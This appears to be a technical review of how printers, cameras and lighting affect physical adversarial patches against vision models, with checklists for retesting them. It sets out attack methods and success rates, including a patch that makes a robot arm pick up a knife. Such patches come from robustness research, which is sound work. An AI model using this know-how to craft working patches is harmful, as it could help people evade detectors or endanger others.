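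The size of the score is hard to interpret because it depends on the list of printable colours. For a pure red, (1, 0, 0), and a list containing only a dull red, (0.8, 0.2, 0.2), and white, the distances are 0.35 and 1.41, and their product is 0.49. Adding a mid-grey and a dark red, (0.5, 0.1, 0.1), to the list lowers the product to 0.22, although the nearest printable colour is still the same dull red. Scores from two papers are therefore comparable only if both used the same list. In this form, the formula also counts each distinct colour once, so a single stray pixel can add as much to the score as a whole background.

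The more serious weakness is the list of colours. Shrestha and colleagues point out that researchers usually compute the score from a generic list, without measuring their own printer. Such a list can include colours that the printer can't make, so a pattern with a perfect score can still print in the wrong colours. It can also omit colours that the printer handles well, which restricts the attacker unnecessarily. The material matters too, because ink on fabric has a different gamut from ink on paper. Tan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *DOEPatch*, added an NPS penalty and a smoothness penalty when they optimised patches for T-shirts.

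Even with a good list of printable colours, the score is just one term in the sum the optimiser minimises, so the optimiser can keep an unprintable colour if it helps the attack enough. A second team therefore can't predict from a low reported NPS how the file will look when they print it.

### Measuring the gamut

The alternative is to measure the printer's colour error. Shrestha and colleagues did this for decals meant to hide a vehicle from a drone's vision model. They printed a chart of 216 colours with the printer and material they planned to use, scanned it, and compared each square with the colour they had requested. They expressed the error as ΔE00, the CIEDE2000 colour difference, which approximates how different two colours look to a person. A difference of about 1 is barely visible when the samples lie side by side. The median error was 14.4, and one square in twenty was off by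 about 25 or more.

The colours also became much duller. Chroma measures how far a colour is from grey:

$$C^* = \sqrt{(a^*)^2 + (b^*)^2}$$

where $a^*$ runs from green to red and $b^*$ from blue to yellow. Mean chroma fell from 60.1 in the file to 32.7 in the scan, a loss of about 46%. Scanners have colour errors of their own, so these figures describe the printer, the material and the scanner together.

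A tester has to use such a chart as a lookup table from measured colours back to requested ones. Suppose the printer turns a requested pure red into brick red. Brick red is then a printable colour, and an optimiser may use it. But if the tester sends brick red to the printer, the result will probably be duller. To obtain brick red, the tester has to request pure red.

Shrestha and colleagues tested whether a smaller gamut weakens an attack. They optimised patches with the same 17 recorded settings but two different sets of permitted colours, running the optimisation three times for each set. One set came from an evenly spaced cube, a common default, and the other contained only colours measured from the chart. They scored every patch on the same 2,534 simulated views of three vehicles. The eleven models were six closed-set segmentation models, which assign each pixel to one class from a fixed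 list, four detectors, and the text-prompted CLIPSeg. The table gives average attack success rates, with an ordinary decal of the same size as the control.

| Model | Control | Colour cube | Measured gamut | Do the three-run ranges separate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3-R101 (segmentation) | 17.3% | 65.5% | 77.5% | Yes |
| FCN-R50 (segmentation) | 1.2% | 18.7% | 21.3% | No |
| SegFormer-B0 (segmentation) | 0.1% | 10.6% | 14.7% | Yes |
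| UPerNet-ConvNeXt-T (segmentation) | 1.0% | 5.0% | 6.0% | No |
| UPerNet-Swin-T (segmentation) | 0.3% | 3.7% | 3.5% | No |
| SegFormer-B2 (segmentation) | 0.0% | 1.2% | 1.7% | Yes |
| CLIPSeg, "a car" | 32.6% | 55.3% | 43.4% | Yes |
| CLIPSeg, "a parked car" | 37.0% | 53.6% | 41.4% | Yes |
| RetinaNet (detector) | 3.4% | 5.4% | 5.1% | No |
| Faster R-CNN (detector) | 1.1% | 3.4% | 2.7% | Barely |
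| FCOS (detector) | 4.9% | 6.6% | 5.6% | Yes |
| YOLOv8n (detector) | 3.7% | 6.2% | 4.4% | Yes |

The measured gamut clearly helped on three of the six closed-set segmentation models. It clearly hurt on CLIPSeg and on two detectors, though the attack barely beat the control on any detector. In the first run, the measured gamut did better on all six closed-set models, so a single run would have been misleading. Three runs per set are still few. Six runs can be split into two unlabelled groups of three in only ten ways, so the smallest possible p-value for one model is 0.10.

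Shrestha and colleagues tested whether the gains came from a printable palette having fewer, duller colours, which might push the optimiser towards the bold shapes that survive at a distance. They found that the choice of hues mattered more than the number of colours or their strength. They tested eleven more patches on SegFormer-B0, including a fresh run of the measured palette, which scored 15.1%. With the number of colours fixed at eight, raising mean chroma from 32.8 to 58.6 left success almost unchanged, at 14.2%, while halving chroma cut it to 10.3%. Palettes of 3, 5, 16 and 32 colours scored 11.0%, 11.9%, 10.7% and 12.6%, with no trend. Three palettes with randomly picked hues scored 3.5%, 11.3% and 13.6%, although the number of colours was fixed and lightness and chroma stayed close to the measured values. The study does not explain why the choice of hues had this effect.

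They optimised each of these palettes only once and say that differences below about four percentage points could be due to chance. The gap between the random palettes is much larger.

All of these comparisons were simulated, with each patch shown on rendered vehicles in the colours of its own set. The comparisons therefore show what an attacker gains or loses by planning for the printer's gamut, but not what happens to the cube patch when a real printer dulls its colours. The study's small physical trial didn't test this either, because it used only the measured-gamut decal.

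### The same patch as a file and as a print

Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025) directly compared digital and printed patches in *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*. They computed patches for five objects with two published attacks, using the default settings of a public software library, and tested them on the detectors YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN. They then printed the patches on heavy paper with a professional printer costing about $35,000 and photographed the objects from half a metre away.

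YOLOv3's mean confidence was 0.96 without a patch, 0.55 with the digital patch and 0.88 with the printed one. For Faster R-CNN, the figures were 0.98, 0.77 and 0.93. The printed patches therefore had about a fifth of the digital patches' effect on YOLOv3 and about a quarter on Faster R-CNN.

The averages hide how uneven the result was. These are the YOLOv3 confidences for each object:

| Object | No patch | Digital patch | Printed patch |
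|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Stop sign | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| Bottle | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| Cup | 0.97 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Potted plant | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.87 |

Almost all of the printed patches' average effect came from the cup. Excluding the cup, mean confidence was 0.95 without a patch and nearly the same with a printed one. The plant scored higher with its printed patch than without one. At a threshold of 0.5, the digital patches hid two of the five objects and the printed patches hid none.

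A digital patch skips the printer, the lighting and the camera, so the comparison measures the loss over the whole print-and-capture chain, not just from printing. The table also has no row for an unoptimised sticker of the same size. Still, it shows that an expensive printer doesn't guarantee that a patch will transfer.

Biton and colleagues also report, as evidence of poor colour reproduction, that an average of 99.34% of pixels differed between the digital patches and their printed versions. This is weak evidence because the count includes every pixel whose value changed at all. Brightening a whole image by one level out of 255 would give a difference of 100%, while painting half of it black might give only 50%. They also took the measurement through cameras, and repeated pictures of an unchanged scene differed in 78% of their pixels by the same count. Measured colour differences on flat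 areas of a chart are more useful because they give the size of the error.

### Four ways to allow for the printer

Attackers can include the printer in the optimisation in several ways, with different amounts of work and different blind spots.

| Method | What the team has to make | What it can miss | What forces a new calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured chart | One printed and scanned chart | Ink spread, camera, lighting | New printer, ink, paper or print settings |
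| Learned colour map | One printed and photographed colour board | Blur, glare, effects of neighbouring colours | Any of those, or a new camera or lamp |
| Print-scan simulation | A set of printed and scanned images | Conditions absent from the training images | New printer, paper or capture device |
| Real printer in the loop | A print and a photograph for every step | Anything that did not vary during the run | Almost any change |

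Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, used a learned colour map to design a printed patch meant to make a robot arm pick up a knife when told to pick up a carrot. The arm is controlled by a model that takes camera images and instructions in everyday language. They printed a board of colours, photographed it in the real setting and trained a small neural network to predict the photographed colour from the colour in the file. The network has three inputs, two layers of 16 units and three outputs, for a total of 387 adjustable numbers. During optimisation, it recolours the patch before the image goes into the robot's model.

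Using a network to predict the printed colours avoids the chart's lookup problem, since the optimiser changes the values in the file and evaluates their predicted appearance. But the network treats each pixel separately, so it can't represent ink spreading from one area into the next. It also models the effects of the lamp and camera along with those of the printer, so a second team that reuses the finished file under a different lamp has a patch made for the wrong conditions.

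The printed patch led the robot to complete the knife task in 5 of 15 trials. Huang and colleagues show that calibrated images look much closer to the real photographs, but they give no success rate without calibration. So the robot trials don't show how much the colour map contributed.

In *Print and Scan Simulation for Adversarial Attacks on Printed Images* (2025), Purnekar, Tondi and colleagues trained two image-generating networks to turn a clean file into an imitation of its printed and scanned copy, including texture and blur as well as colour. They used about 100 scanned prints from one Kyocera laser printer as training data. The team then added the networks to the random transformations in expectation over transformation (EOT).

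The first target was a model that identifies which printer produced a document. This case is unusually hard because printing the altered document restores the traces that the attack removed. One attack fooled the model on 25% of 20 reprinted documents with ordinary EOT, and on 70% with the simulation added. The second test used pictures of cars with altered number plates, which were printed and then photographed with a phone. Of the 19 pictures that had fooled the plate detector as digital files, 11 still fooled it with ordinary EOT, and 14 did with the simulation added.

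These gains are only partly due to the simulation. In the document test, the runs with the simulation could change each pixel by up to 0.4 of the full range, compared with 0.15 for ordinary EOT. For the plates, the limit was 48 levels out of 255 with the simulation and 16 without, and the runs with the simulation also took 50% more steps. A stronger alteration would probably survive printing better even without the simulation. A fair test would give ordinary EOT the same limits.

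The fourth method doesn't model the printer at all. In Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, the printer and a phone camera are part of the optimisation loop. At each step, the team printed the current images, photographed the sheet, cropped out the pictures and measured the classifier's error on them. To decide how to change the file, they need to know how each file pixel affects that error, and nobody can differentiate a printer. Their solution was to write the photographed image as

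$$d(x + \delta) = x + \delta + C$$

where $x$ is the original image, $\delta$ is the alteration, $d$ stands for printing and photographing, and $C$ is the difference that printing and photographing made. They treat $C$ as a constant when computing the next change. In effect, they assume that brightening a pixel in the file brightens the same pixel in the photograph. Since their attacks use only the direction of each change and not its size, a rough assumption is often enough. It should fail where the printer maps several requested colours to the same edge of its gamut, because changing the file there changes nothing on paper. It also fails if the crop is slightly out of place.

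Xu and colleagues used six images and 113 printed sheets. Without any attack, the classifier labelled five of the six photographs correctly. With an ordinary many-step attack limited to 4 levels out of 255, it labelled three correctly, and with the version tuned to the real printer, none. At a limit of 2 levels, the ordinary attack left three correct and the printer-tuned attack left two. The printer-tuned patterns were weaker when the classifier was given the digital files. At the 4-level limit, it still labelled three of the six files correctly, compared with none for the ordinary attack. A team that screened the files digitally before printing might therefore discard an attack that works on paper.

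The team photographed each sheet only once, so the zeros come from single captures of six images. They developed each pattern using one Canon printer and one phone, so it may depend on that combination. Anyone reproducing the method should rerun the whole loop on their own equipment.

### Checking a print before the attack test

The following checks need a ruler, a flatbed scanner and free software. A spectrophotometer, which measures colour directly, is better than a scanner if one is available.

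1. Write down the printer, ink or toner, paper, finish, resolution, profile and rendering intent. Switch off page scaling and automatic photo enhancement, and make sure that only one program converts the colours.
2. Print the pattern, a chart of 216 colours and a few lines of decreasing width on the same paper with the same settings. Add squares for the main colours of the pattern itself, because an average over the chart can hide a large error in the one red that matters.
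3. Print an unoptimised control pattern of the same size in the same way. Leave inkjet prints to dry overnight, since their colours can shift as they dry.
4. Measure the width and height of the pattern with the ruler. A printer can stretch one direction more than the other.
5. Scan everything with automatic corrections off. Average the colour over the middle of each square and compute ΔE00 against the file. Report the median, the 95th percentile and the change in mean chroma.
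6. Find the thinnest printed line that is still distinct and compare it with the smallest feature of the pattern. Ignore losses too small for the camera to see at the closest test distance.
7. Print two more copies and compare the three with one another. This shows how much the printer varies with nothing changed.
8. Paste the scanned pattern into a clean digital image, in place of the original file, and run the model. Do the same with the scanned control.

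The last check is the most useful for locating a fault. If the file fools the model in that image but the scan of its print doesn't, the loss happened in printing or scanning, before the test camera or lighting was involved. If both work, a later failure probably comes from the capture. A pattern tuned to a particular printer and camera may fail as a file but work as a scan.

If the original team can spare one of its prints, the second team should scan it in the same session as its own. Most of the scanner's error then affects both prints in the same way, and the team can compare the remaining difference with the variation between copies. Matching the colours of the original print is a better aim than matching those in the file, because the published result came from the print.

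None of these studies gives a colour difference beyond which attacks stop working. ΔE00 is based on human colour perception, so it may overstate or understate how much a colour change affects a model. The tester therefore has to choose a tolerance for each pattern, and should do so before testing the attack. Otherwise the tester can too easily keep reprinting until the attack works, or accept a poor print because the attack fails.

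## Photographing the pattern with different cameras

If the print has passed its checks and the attack still fails, the tester should look at the camera next. Two cameras photographing the same sticker from the same position under the same lamp give the model different pixel values, because their lenses, sensors and built-in image processing differ.

### From the lens to the model's input

The lens spreads every point of the scene over a small area of the sensor. This blur weakens thin stripes long before it affects broad areas of colour, and it usually gets worse towards the corners of the frame. A tester should therefore focus by hand, fix the aperture and zoom, and keep the pattern in the same part of the picture.

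On the sensor, each pixel sits behind a red, green or blue filter and turns the light that gets through into electrons. Zhang, Dong and Heide (2021), in *All You Need is RAW*, write the resulting raw value as

$$I(x,y) = b + n_q + \kappa \min\Big(e_s,\; n_d + n_I + \sum_{\lambda} e(x,y,\lambda)\Big)$$

Here $e(x,y,\lambda)$ is the number of electrons that light of wavelength $\lambda$ releases at that pixel, and $n_d$ and $n_I$ are the numbers of electrons that the sensor adds even in the dark. A pixel holds at most $e_s$ electrons. The camera multiplies the count by a gain $\kappa$, adds a black level $b$, and makes a small error $n_q$ when it rounds the result to a digital value.

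Noise varies from one photograph to the next. The maximum value a pixel can record can also distort strong colours. In an orange area, the red pixels reach that maximum first. Once they do, a longer exposure raises only the green and blue values, which shifts the orange towards yellow. The sensor also can't record stripes narrower than its pixels, and these may appear in the photograph as broad, false stripes.

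Each raw pixel has only one colour value. Demosaicing fills in the other two from neighbouring pixels, as *Reconfiguring the Imaging Pipeline for Computer Vision* (2017) explains. In the usual layout, half the pixels are green and a quarter each are red and blue, so the camera samples red and blue only at every second pixel in each direction. Thin red and blue stripes may merge into purple at a width where black and white stripes stay separate. Few cameras let the user change the demosaicing, but a tester who saves raw files can demosaic them all with the same software.

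Noise reduction averages similar pixels, which smooths away faint texture but mostly spares strong edges, so it can weaken a subtle alteration more than a bold sticker. Phones may also align and merge a burst of frames into one picture, as *Mobile Computational Photography* (2021) describes. Denoising and demosaicing cause most of the distortion in the standard pipeline of *A Reference-Free Framework for Evaluating Single-Frame ISP Pipelines* (2026), because software can reverse the colour and tone steps.

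White balance multiplies the red, green and blue channels by separate gains so that grey objects look grey under the lamp. A colour matrix then mixes the channels to convert the sensor's colours into standard ones. Manufacturers typically choose these values for aesthetic effect, according to *Reconfiguring the Imaging Pipeline for Computer Vision*, so one printed red can come out as two reds on two brands of phone. Automatic white balance estimates the colour of the light from the scene, and a large red sticker may shift that estimate. If the control object shifts it differently, the comparison measures the change in white balance as well as the effect of the pattern.

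The tone curve brightens dark areas and compresses bright ones. With a common curve, in which the output is the input raised to the power 1/2.2, raising the light from 2% to 4% of the maximum changes the pixel by about 16 levels out of 255, while raising it from 90% to 92% changes it by about two. A pattern that depends on small differences between pale colours may therefore disappear in a well-lit photograph. Many cameras also adjust the curve locally, so the sticker's surroundings affect its contrast.

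Sharpening raises contrast at edges. This may restore some of the detail the lens blurred, or disturb the pattern by adding outlines that aren't on the print. JPEG compression then splits the image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, stores fine detail in each block coarsely, and usually keeps colour at a lower resolution than brightness.

Finally, software shrinks the picture for the model. If it reduces a photograph from 4,000 pixels wide to 640, each pixel in the smaller picture replaces about 39 pixels from the camera. Good resizing software averages those pixels, which removes much of the difference in noise and sharpness between two cameras but not the difference in colour. Software that just keeps about every sixth pixel in each direction preserves the noise and can create false stripes.

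Resizing also makes the effect of distance hard to separate from that of camera quality. In *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, the patches became less effective as the camera moved back, but the detector also became worse at finding a person-shaped cut-out with no patch. Using a camera with a wider view has a similar effect to moving back, because the pattern covers fewer pixels.

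| Step | What to fix | What to record if the camera won't allow it |
|---|---|---|
| Lens | Focus, aperture, zoom, place in the frame | A photograph of a fine line chart |
| Sensor | Exposure time, gain (ISO), resolution | The values stored with each picture |
| Demosaicing | Raw files and one converter | Camera model and firmware version |
| Noise reduction | Off, with burst modes off | The mode, and a photograph of a flat grey card |
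| White balance and colour | Gains and colour matrix | A colour chart photographed in the same light |
| Tone curve | One curve for the whole picture | A strip of known greys |
| Sharpening | Off | A photograph of a black-and-white edge |
| Compression | Lossless files, or one JPEG quality | The untouched original file |
| Resizing | The same code, crop and input size | Software version and resizing method |

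Phones offer more of these controls than their ordinary camera apps show. The Android Developers reference for programmers lists white-balance gains, a colour matrix, exposure and white-balance locks, and focus modes. It also describes automatic framing, which crops and zooms to keep objects in the centre and should be off in a test. A copy of the reference at IUT Fontainebleau, a French technical institute, lists controls for sharpening and video stabilisation.

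Not every phone supports every control. According to a copy of the Android source code hosted by e Foundation, only devices with full camera capability must offer an "off" setting for noise reduction. One setting can also cancel another. Under Android's *metadata definitions*, a manual colour matrix has no effect while automatic white balance is on. The tester should therefore photograph a colour chart to check that the settings took effect.

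### The same raw image through different processors

The processing inside a camera can determine whether an attack works, even with the same sensor data and the same model. Phan, Mannan and Heide (2021) showed this in *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines*. They displayed 1,000 photographs on a monitor, captured them with one camera, added faint alterations to the raw files and passed the files through four image signal processors (ISPs). Two were commercial chips, the Movidius Myriad 2 and the ARM Mali C71. The other two were software, one that only demosaiced the image and one that also smoothed it with a bilateral filter. The researchers classified the results with the same classifier design, tuned to the ISPs' output.

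Each row of the table is an attack computed for one ISP, and each column is the ISP that processed the altered file.

| Attack computed for | Myriad 2 | Mali C71 | Bilateral filter | Demosaicing only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myriad 2 | 93.5% | 28.4% | 31.3% | 39.7% |
| Mali C71 | 34.3% | 94.4% | 14.5% | 18.7% |
| Bilateral filter | 29.8% | 18.9% | 97.3% | 94.3% |
| Demosaicing only | 25.2% | 23.3% | 40.4% | 98.2% |

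Only about a third of the attacks transferred between the two commercial chips. The real gap is probably wider, because an attack had to produce the chosen label to count as a success on its own ISP, while any wrong label counted on another. On the software ISPs, attacks computed with the smoothing step nearly always worked without it, but most attacks computed without smoothing failed with it. That is some reason to develop a pattern on the harsher pipeline.

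Phan and colleagues could also make an attack selective. When they optimised it to fool one ISP but not the others, success on the intended ISP stayed above 92%, and transfer to each of the others fell below 5%. In a separate test, they kept the ISP the same and altered the picture on the monitor to fool the system when it used one lens but not when it used another. This worked about 90% of the time, with under 10% transfer to the other lens.

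These alterations were faint and the team tuned them to each image, so a coarse printed sticker should depend less on the camera's image signal processor (ISP). But an unfamiliar ISP is enough on its own to explain why a subtle attack fails a retest.

### One person, six cameras

The most direct test with printed patches is *Revisiting Adversarial Patches for Designing Camera-Agnostic Attacks against Person Detection* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2024). The team wanted a patch that would hide a person from YOLOv5, a later YOLO detector, whatever camera took the picture. They used a Sony camera, a Canon camera and four phones: an iPhone 15, a Redmi K20, a Huawei P50 and a Samsung S22.

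One participant carried a patch and another stood nearby without one. In each of four sessions, the team took five images per camera with each patch, so each percentage in the table below is based on 20 images. The team took 720 images of the six patches. AdvPatch (2019) and T-SEA (2023) are older published attacks. The new patch is CAP (camera-agnostic patch), and the team also made two reduced versions of it.

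| Patch | Sony | Canon | iPhone | Redmi | Huawei | Samsung | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| AdvPatch | 20% | 35% | 0% | 10% | 20% | 20% | 17.5% |
| T-SEA | 0% | 0% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.8% |
| CAP without the ISP model | 55% | 70% | 60% | 75% | 85% | 75% | 70.0% |
| CAP without adversarial optimisation | 75% | 65% | 70% | 70% | 80% | 50% | 68.3% |
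| Full CAP | 95% | 95% | 100% | 90% | 100% | 95% | 95.8% |

To allow for the camera, Wei and colleagues needed an ISP that an optimiser could work through, but ordinary ISP software doesn't provide a way to calculate how each output pixel depends on the input. They trained a neural network to imitate an ISP, using 2,270 pairs of images from an open-source simulator. The network takes a picture and six settings, which the team's project page lists as gamma, a colour matrix, brightness and contrast, hue and saturation, and two kinds of smoothing.

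The optimisation then alternates between two sides. For 20 steps, the attacker's side changes the patch $P$ to increase the detector's error $L$ while the settings $\Theta$ stay fixed. For the next 20, the defender's side changes the settings to reduce the error while the patch stays fixed. The aim is roughly

$$\max_P \; \min_{\Theta} \; L(P, \Theta)$$

whereas expectation over transformation (EOT) would maximise the average of $L$ over random settings. The version "without adversarial optimisation" does draw its settings at random, so it is close to ordinary EOT over ISP settings. The full version keeps looking for the settings that hurt the current patch most and then repairs the patch against them.

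The simulation covers a small part of a camera, leaving out the lens, exposure time, aperture and ISO. The network processes the patch alone before software pastes it into an ordinary photograph, whereas a real ISP processes the whole scene. For comparison, the simulator in *Generating Training Data for Denoising Real RGB Images via Camera Pipeline Simulation* (2019) has over 70 parameters and still omits automatic exposure and white balance. The Wei team's slides list lens simulation, industrial cameras and other detectors as future work.

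### How much of the difference comes from the camera

The full patch clearly outperformed AdvPatch in these trials. It hid the person in 115 of 120 images, compared with 21 of 120 for AdvPatch, and did better on every camera. Random noise never hid the person. It is less clear whether the cameras caused AdvPatch's failures.

With 20 images, each image changes the success rate by five percentage points. Four successes in 20 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 6% to 44%. If AdvPatch worked equally well on all six cameras, differences at least as large as those in the table would occur by chance roughly 9% of the time. For the two reduced versions of CAP, differences as large as those observed would occur by chance even more often. Five images from one session also share lighting and pose, so they provide less information than five separate trials. The difference between 35%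 on the Canon and 0% on the iPhone is suggestive, but some gap between the best and worst of six cameras is expected by chance.

AdvPatch was also weak before any camera was involved. The team made every patch a fifth as tall as the person. At that size, AdvPatch's success rate in the digital test, on 855 people in 288 images, was 19.7%, close to its average of 17.5% on the real cameras. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the digital test kept every box with a confidence above 0.001, while the team used a threshold of 0.25 for the photographs. AdvPatch might have done better digitally at 0.25, which would mean that printing and photographing it caused a larger loss, but we can't tell from the published figures how large that loss was. Full CAP scored 54.4% digitally and 95.8% in photographs, and the camera alone doesn't explain that increase.

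T-SEA's fall from 44.5% to 0.8% has a similar problem. Wei and colleagues attribute the drop to the detector drawing several boxes around one person. In the photographs, they counted an attack as failed if any box remained, even one covering half the body.

They also claim that ISP processing "inherently attenuates attack performance". Their digital results go the other way. These are success rates with no simulated ISP and with four different settings of one:

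| Patch | None | ISP 1 | ISP 2 | ISP 3 | ISP 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 7.3% | 14.9% | 11.0% | 10.9% | 8.5% |
| AdvPatch | 19.7% | 38.3% | 30.4% | 28.2% | 22.9% |
| T-SEA | 44.5% | 53.0% | 52.7% | 44.7% | 47.4% |
| Full CAP | 54.4% | 64.5% | 73.8% | 57.4% | 68.2% |

The team tested five more published patches, and success rose in 35 of 36 comparisons across all nine rows. Random noise also succeeded more often, so part of the rise is unrelated to the attacks. But AdvPatch's lead over noise also grew, from 12.4 percentage points to between 14.4 and 23.4.

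They support their claim by citing Zhang and colleagues, whose software defence converts a digital adversarial image into an estimated raw image and back, which can remove a faint alteration. That work doesn't test what a camera does to a printed patch. The evidence better fits Phan and colleagues' description that ISPs can "destroy, introduce or amplify" adversarial patterns.

A reduced version of CAP without any ISP model still worked in 84 of 120 photographs, four times as many as AdvPatch, so most of CAP's improvement over AdvPatch must have another source. Adding the ISP model with random settings left the count about the same, at 82, while the two-sided optimisation raised it to 115. Searching for the worst settings may therefore matter more than modelling a camera, and the same search over plain changes of colour and blur might work just as well. However, the team evaluated only one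 patch of each kind, and a second run of the optimisation could produce a weaker or stronger one.

The most useful result for a retester comes from Wei and colleagues' test of defences. When they applied JPEG compression to the photographs, the attack's success rate rose from 70.0% to 90.8% for the patch without the ISP model and from 68.3% to 89.2% for the one without adversarial optimisation. Full CAP fell from 95.8% to 93.3%, so compression removed nearly all of its advantage. A general loss of picture quality is an unlikely explanation, because in the digital test compression barely affected the detection of people without patches. A second team could easily add or remove a software step like this without noticing, and here it changed the results for two of the three patches by about 20 points.

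Direct comparisons between camera models are rare, and paper titles can mislead. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Multi-Camera Systems* (Răduţoiu, Sperl and colleagues, 2023) used three identical webcams 70 cm apart, so it tested attacks from several positions at once, but not on different hardware. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) has 20 trials per setting, but the settings are distances and angles. A preprint, *Challenging AI+Camera Systems with Physical Adversarial Attacks*, describes nearly the same two-sided method as CAP and reports more stable attacks across several types of camera. A stronger check would be for an independent team to run the original CAP patch on other cameras.

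### When the same camera disagrees with itself

A tester needs to know how much one camera's pictures of the same scene vary before attributing a difference to a change of camera. Biton and colleagues photographed an unchanged laboratory scene four times at 30-second intervals with each of three cameras, then compared consecutive pictures.

| Camera | Pixels that changed | Largest change in any pixel (of 255) |
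|---|---|---|
| ZED2i stereo camera | 89–90% | 45–87 |
| iPhone 16 | 68–79% | 33–78 |
| YI dash camera | 71–72% | 88–125 |

As in Biton and colleagues' comparison of digital and printed patches, the percentages include even the smallest changes. The largest changes are more worrying, although a slight camera movement could produce them in a few pixels along a sharp edge. Biton and colleagues didn't run a detector on these pictures, so we can't estimate from this test how often noise alone makes a successful attack fail.

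For *Robust Assessment of Real-World Adversarial Examples*, Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero (2020) fixed the camera's white balance, exposure and focus by hand, placed a vase in front of it and recorded 500 frames of each motionless scene. With no patch present, they tried ten combinations of distance and lamp. YOLO v2 found the vase in at least 499 frames in six combinations, in no frames in one, and in 182, 298 and 404 frames in the other three. A single photograph of one of those three scenes could easily give the wrong impression of how reliably YOLO v2 detects the vase.

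Noise probably matters most when the detector's score is close to its threshold. A tester can check for this by taking about 20 pictures of each scene with nothing moving. If the detector gives the same answer every time, a different answer on another camera is worth investigating, but if its answers vary, one picture from each camera isn't enough to compare the cameras. The vase experiment also included a plain white square as a control. Across all conditions, the square hid the vase more effectively than one of the three adversarial patches, which is a good reason to photograph the control with every camera too.

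### Separating the camera from the printer

The basic design is to photograph two prints with two cameras in all four combinations. In this invented example, each figure is the number of photographs, out of 20, in which the attack succeeds:

| | Camera 1 | Camera 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Print A | 18 | 7 |
| Print B | 17 | 6 |

Switching from camera 1 to camera 2 reduces the number of successes by 11 with either print, while switching from print A to print B reduces it by only one, so the drop comes mainly from the camera. If print B on camera 2 were the only weak combination, the drop would come from the printer and camera together. For example, the second printer might dull a red slightly, and the second camera's colour matrix might dull it further until the pattern stops working. A team that changed the printer and camera together would only have results for print A on camera 1 and print B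 on camera 2, and couldn't tell these cases apart.

A fair comparison requires the pattern to cover the same number of pixels at the model's input with both cameras. The tester can adjust the zoom or crop the picture, but shouldn't move one camera closer, because that also changes the perspective. Both cameras should shoot from the same spot, with the lamps and the settings in the earlier table fixed. In each session the tester photographs the pattern, the control and the bare object, alternating the cameras so that a slow change in the light affects both. The tester also saves a raw file with each ordinary picture.

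If the camera does make a difference, further comparisons can narrow down the cause:

| Comparison | What stays the same | What a change in success points to |
|---|---|---|
| Raw files from both cameras, one converter | Print, most of the processing | Lens or sensor |
| One raw file, several converters | Print, lens, sensor | Demosaicing, noise reduction, colour, tone or sharpening |
| One finished picture at several JPEG qualities | Everything up to compression | Compression |
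| One finished picture, several resizing methods | Everything up to resizing | Resizing |
| The digital pattern on a monitor, both cameras | The displayed file | The camera, with no printer involved |

The second comparison follows Phan and colleagues' design and needs no new photographs. If success changes between converters, the tester can switch on the processing steps one at a time to find the one responsible. The first comparison needs care because even a shared converter applies a different colour matrix to each sensor. If the gap between cameras remains, the tester can use the chart to match the colours before attributing the gap to the lens.

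A monitor is also a quick way to try many patterns, and Răduţoiu and colleagues used one to show hundreds to their webcams. But a monitor emits its own light, can show strong colours that a printer can't, and has a pixel grid that may create false stripes in the photograph. A monitor test can reveal that two cameras differ, but not how well the printed attack would work on either.

These comparisons all use locked settings, which help the tester find a cause but may not match how the camera behaves in normal use. The tester should repeat the main trial with automatic settings on, particularly if the original team used a phone in its normal mode. An attack that works only with the white balance locked may still support a claim about the model, but it doesn't show that the attack works when the phone is used normally.

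## Varying the light, distance and angle

The stop-sign sticker worked less well outdoors than indoors, but the background had changed along with the light. To find out how light affects a print, a tester has to vary the light while keeping the camera and pattern in place, and measure the light instead of just calling it "bright" or "dim".

### What a lamp does to a print

For matt ink, the value in each of the camera's three colour channels adds up contributions from every wavelength $\lambda$:

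$$c_k = \int L(\lambda)\,R(\lambda)\,S_k(\lambda)\,d\lambda$$

Here $L$ is the light that reaches the print, $R$ is the share of it that the ink reflects, and $S_k$ is the sensitivity of channel $k$ (red, green or blue).

If the lamp gets brighter without changing colour, the red, green and blue values all grow by the same factor. A camera on automatic exposure cancels most of this by letting in less light. With the exposure fixed, the pale parts of the pattern soon reach the highest value the sensor can record, which is called clipping. For example, two neighbouring areas that reflect 80% and 40% of the light might be recorded at 0.8 and 0.4 of the maximum. Doubling the light moves the darker area to 0.8, but the paler one stops at 1.0, so the contrast falls from 2:1 to 1.25:1. If the light doubles again, both areas reach 1.0 and the edge between them disappears.

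Colour temperature, measured in kelvins, describes how warm or cool white light looks. Warm household bulbs are around 3000 K and daylight is around 6500 K. White balance corrects for much of the difference. *Brightness-Restricted Adversarial Attack Patch* (2023) describes photographs of printed patches under both kinds of light and reports that a deliberately dimmed patch worked about as well as an ordinary one. That result doesn't isolate the effect of colour temperature, because it compares patches rather than lights, and the warm light was indoors while the cool light was outdoors.

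Two lamps with the same colour temperature can have very different spectra. Sunlight contains every visible wavelength, while a fluorescent tube or an LED may give out most of its light in a few narrow bands. Two inks can therefore match under one lamp and differ under another, an effect called metamerism. Suppose a camera's red channel responds equally to two wavelengths. Ink A reflects 50% of both, and ink B reflects 80% of the first and 20% of the second. Under a lamp that gives one unit of each, both inks produce a red reading of 1.0. Under a lamp that gives 1.5 units of the first and 0.5 of the second, ink A still produces 1.0 but ink B produces 1.3.

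*One-to-Many Spectral Upsampling of Reflectances and Transmittances* (2023) includes a computer-rendered pattern that is invisible in standard daylight but appears under a standard fluorescent lamp. Yamaguchi, Tsuchida and colleagues (2024), in *Controlling the color appearance of objects by optimizing the illumination spectrum*, propose a lighting system that adjusts the lamp spectrum to make given materials match or differ in colour. Different materials can also match in colour to a camera. According to *Off the Planckian Locus* (2025), a paper on colour correction in cameras, such matches are more common under narrow-band light, and ordinary colour correction can't resolve them.

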